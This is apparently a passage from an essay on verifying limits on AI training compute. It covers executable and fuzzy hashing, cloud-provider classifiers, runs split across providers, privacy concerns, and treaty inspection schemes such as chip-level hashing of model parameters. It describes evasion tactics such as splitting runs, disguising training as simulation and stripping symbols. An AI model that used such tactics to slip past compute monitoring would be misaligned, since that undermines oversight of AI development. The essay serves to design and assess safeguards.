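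A hash could still help as supporting evidence. Suppose a customer's 5,000 GPUs appear from their counter readings to be training a model, but the customer says they are running a weather simulation. The provider could ask for the executable, compare its symbol names with those of the public version, and run it briefly to see whether it produces similar readings. A good match would make the explanation more believable, but the customer might submit one file and run another unless the hash is attested.

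The provider and the regulator may want different thresholds for the same classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer runs. A provider would probably require stronger evidence before flagging a paying customer. If the law lets the provider set the threshold, the provider will have a commercial incentive to choose one that misses more runs.

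### Runs split across providers

Each provider sees only its own machines, which is a serious objection to relying on providers. A developer who needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations could buy 4 × 10^24 from each of three companies, and none of them would see a run above the EU's threshold. Ansari notes that classifiers also become less accurate when training is spread across providers.

One response is to start counting well below the threshold. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari summarises, want providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at data or code. With a warning at a quarter of the threshold, or 2.5 × 10^24 operations, all three companies in the example would report the customer. Somebody would still have to combine the three reports, which works only if the identity checks reveal that the accounts have the same owner.

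Seferis and Fist argue that such splitting is detectable if every provider can recognise training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari agree with this condition but point out that the defence fails if customers can disguise the work, and a few disguises got past their own classifier.

Splitting a run also requires the sites to exchange gradients, which normally takes far more bandwidth than sending text to and from a finished model. A provider might notice heavy, regular traffic between its machines and another company's. This sign is becoming less reliable, because better methods for distributed training need less communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

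Executable hashes might help to connect the parts of a training run split across the three sites, although nobody seems to have proposed this. The sites have to run compatible training software, and the developer would probably use the same program at each. If the providers compared hashes, an exact match would reveal an unchanged private trainer, and a fuzzy match might reveal a rebuilt one. A match on a standard PyTorch container would not be evidence of a shared run, since thousands of honest customers use the same image. A careful developer could also strip the symbols from the trainer or give its functions different names at each site. By sharing hashes, the providers would also disclose to competitors what software their customers run.

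### What a hash reveals about a customer

Anyone with a copy of a program can use its ssdeep signature to identify it, although nobody can reconstruct the program from the signature. A drug company's hashes could therefore show which simulation package it uses and when it switched to another. Some cloud companies develop AI models, so they may be competing with the customers whose hashes they hold.

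Fuzzy hashes reveal more than exact ones. The exact hash of a private training program is meaningless to anyone who lacks the file, but a fuzzy hash may show that the developer adapted the program from a particular open-source project. A series of fuzzy hashes shows how often the developer changes the code and roughly by how much, and comparing two customers' hashes may show that they share software.

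Adding a random string to a file before hashing it protects an exact hash against guessing, but not a fuzzy hash. A few dozen random bytes at the end of a large executable would normally change only one character in each string of an ssdeep signature, so the program would remain recognisable.

It would be safer for the provider to compare the hashes itself, record only the result ("resembles GROMACS" or "no match") and delete the signatures. A research centre could do the same when an allocation ends. Its logs are personal data under EU law because they link programs to named researchers. Power readings and GPU counters reveal less about the software, though they still show when a customer is busy and perhaps what kind of work it is doing.

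Storing only hashes still leaves a risk of surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware monitoring to intrude on privacy or suppress legitimate activities, and they want rules on who may see the information and act on it. The same applies to a national database of program hashes, which would contain no source code but could show which groups use encryption tools or study a politically sensitive subject.

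### What inspectors would verify under an agreement

An international inspector has to assume that a government may be helping to hide the violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspector's task into four parts:

- confirm that the declared work really took place;
- confirm that this work followed the rules;
- confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
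- confirm that there are no hidden data centres.

A violator would choose whichever part is easiest to defeat, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. An executable's hash could help a little with the first part and hardly at all with the others.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to submit all the training code and data in advance, along with an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only approved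 techniques.

The two nanoGPT models from earlier show why a hash can't enforce such limits. With 20 word pieces of training data per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the computation is

Small: 6 × 123.5 million × 2.47 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^18

Large: 6 × 12.84 billion × 256.8 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10^22

The small and large runs use the same executables, but only the large one needs approval. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, so it could complete the large run in about two weeks. It would need two years to reach the banned level.

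The draft also proposes a different way to handle harmless changes. The treaty's technical body would approve a set of small modifications before a run starts, and the developer would report each one it made. The inspector would then judge a change by what it does rather than by how much of the file it alters.

For monitored sites, Scher and colleagues list cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, declarations of workloads, and re-running some of the declared work. Executable hashes are not on the list. If these methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

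### Hashes of model parameters, and chips that do other work

One proposal does rely on hashes, but they are hashes of the model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes the following procedure:

1. At random times, a chip's firmware copies the model parameters in its memory and records a cryptographic hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps the copy, along with a transcript of the run that includes its settings, training data and intermediate results.
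3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. The developer provides the transcript that explains each hash, and a protected procedure re-runs parts of the training to check it.

The exact hash prevents the developer from substituting different parameters later. The check on the re-run can still allow for rounding differences, because it compares the parameters themselves. A fuzzy hash would not help, because rounding can slightly change numbers throughout the file, and ssdeep works poorly when changes are scattered.

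Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses 314 of them for a year, which is enough for about 10^25 operations at full speed. If each chip records its parameters every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the chips in use will have done so within a month. A randomly chosen chip then contains evidence with probability

q = 314/100,000 × 0.95 ≈ 0.003.

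For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need

n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 771

chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, which needs only ten chips for a year, the number rises to about 24,300. These figures apply to runs of at least twice the permitted size, because parameters recorded before a run passes the limit prove nothing.

Shavit also considers owners who each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Inspectors could then sample from all the world's chips as a single pool. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had actively inspecting nuclear sites in 2021.

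Inspectors also need to know whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares one training run of 10^25 operations. If the chips worked at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the run took 6.9 million chip-hours, which leaves only 4 per cent unexplained. At 50 per cent, it took 5.6 million, and the remaining 1.6 million would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 further operations, three times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The inspector therefore has to estimate the best achievable speed. An honest but inefficient operator may struggle to explain the gap.

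Chips that do work other than AI training are also difficult to check. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell training from a job such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to remain exempt for now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that operators move such jobs to ordinary processors, or that inspectors analyse the code or the movement of data. Inspectors could also re-run a simulation between two randomly chosen checkpoints and compare the results.

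A fuzzy hash could show that a supposed climate job resembles ICON, but a state could add a training routine to ICON and keep the resemblance. An exact hash of a reviewed, reproducible build is better evidence, and re-running part of the job tests whether the program produced the declared results. Shavit comes closest to using executables when he suggests that chips log their compiled code, so that inspectors can match it to the developer's source code and find where the parameters are in memory. Inspectors would need the code itself for this, so a similarity score would not be enough.

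Fuzzy hashes have no role in deciding whether a treaty site complies, but they could help a reviewer choose which files to read first. A missed run could defeat the agreement's purpose, and a false accusation could also damage the agreement. For ambiguous findings, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and only later more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. An unfamiliar executable might justify a request for clarification.
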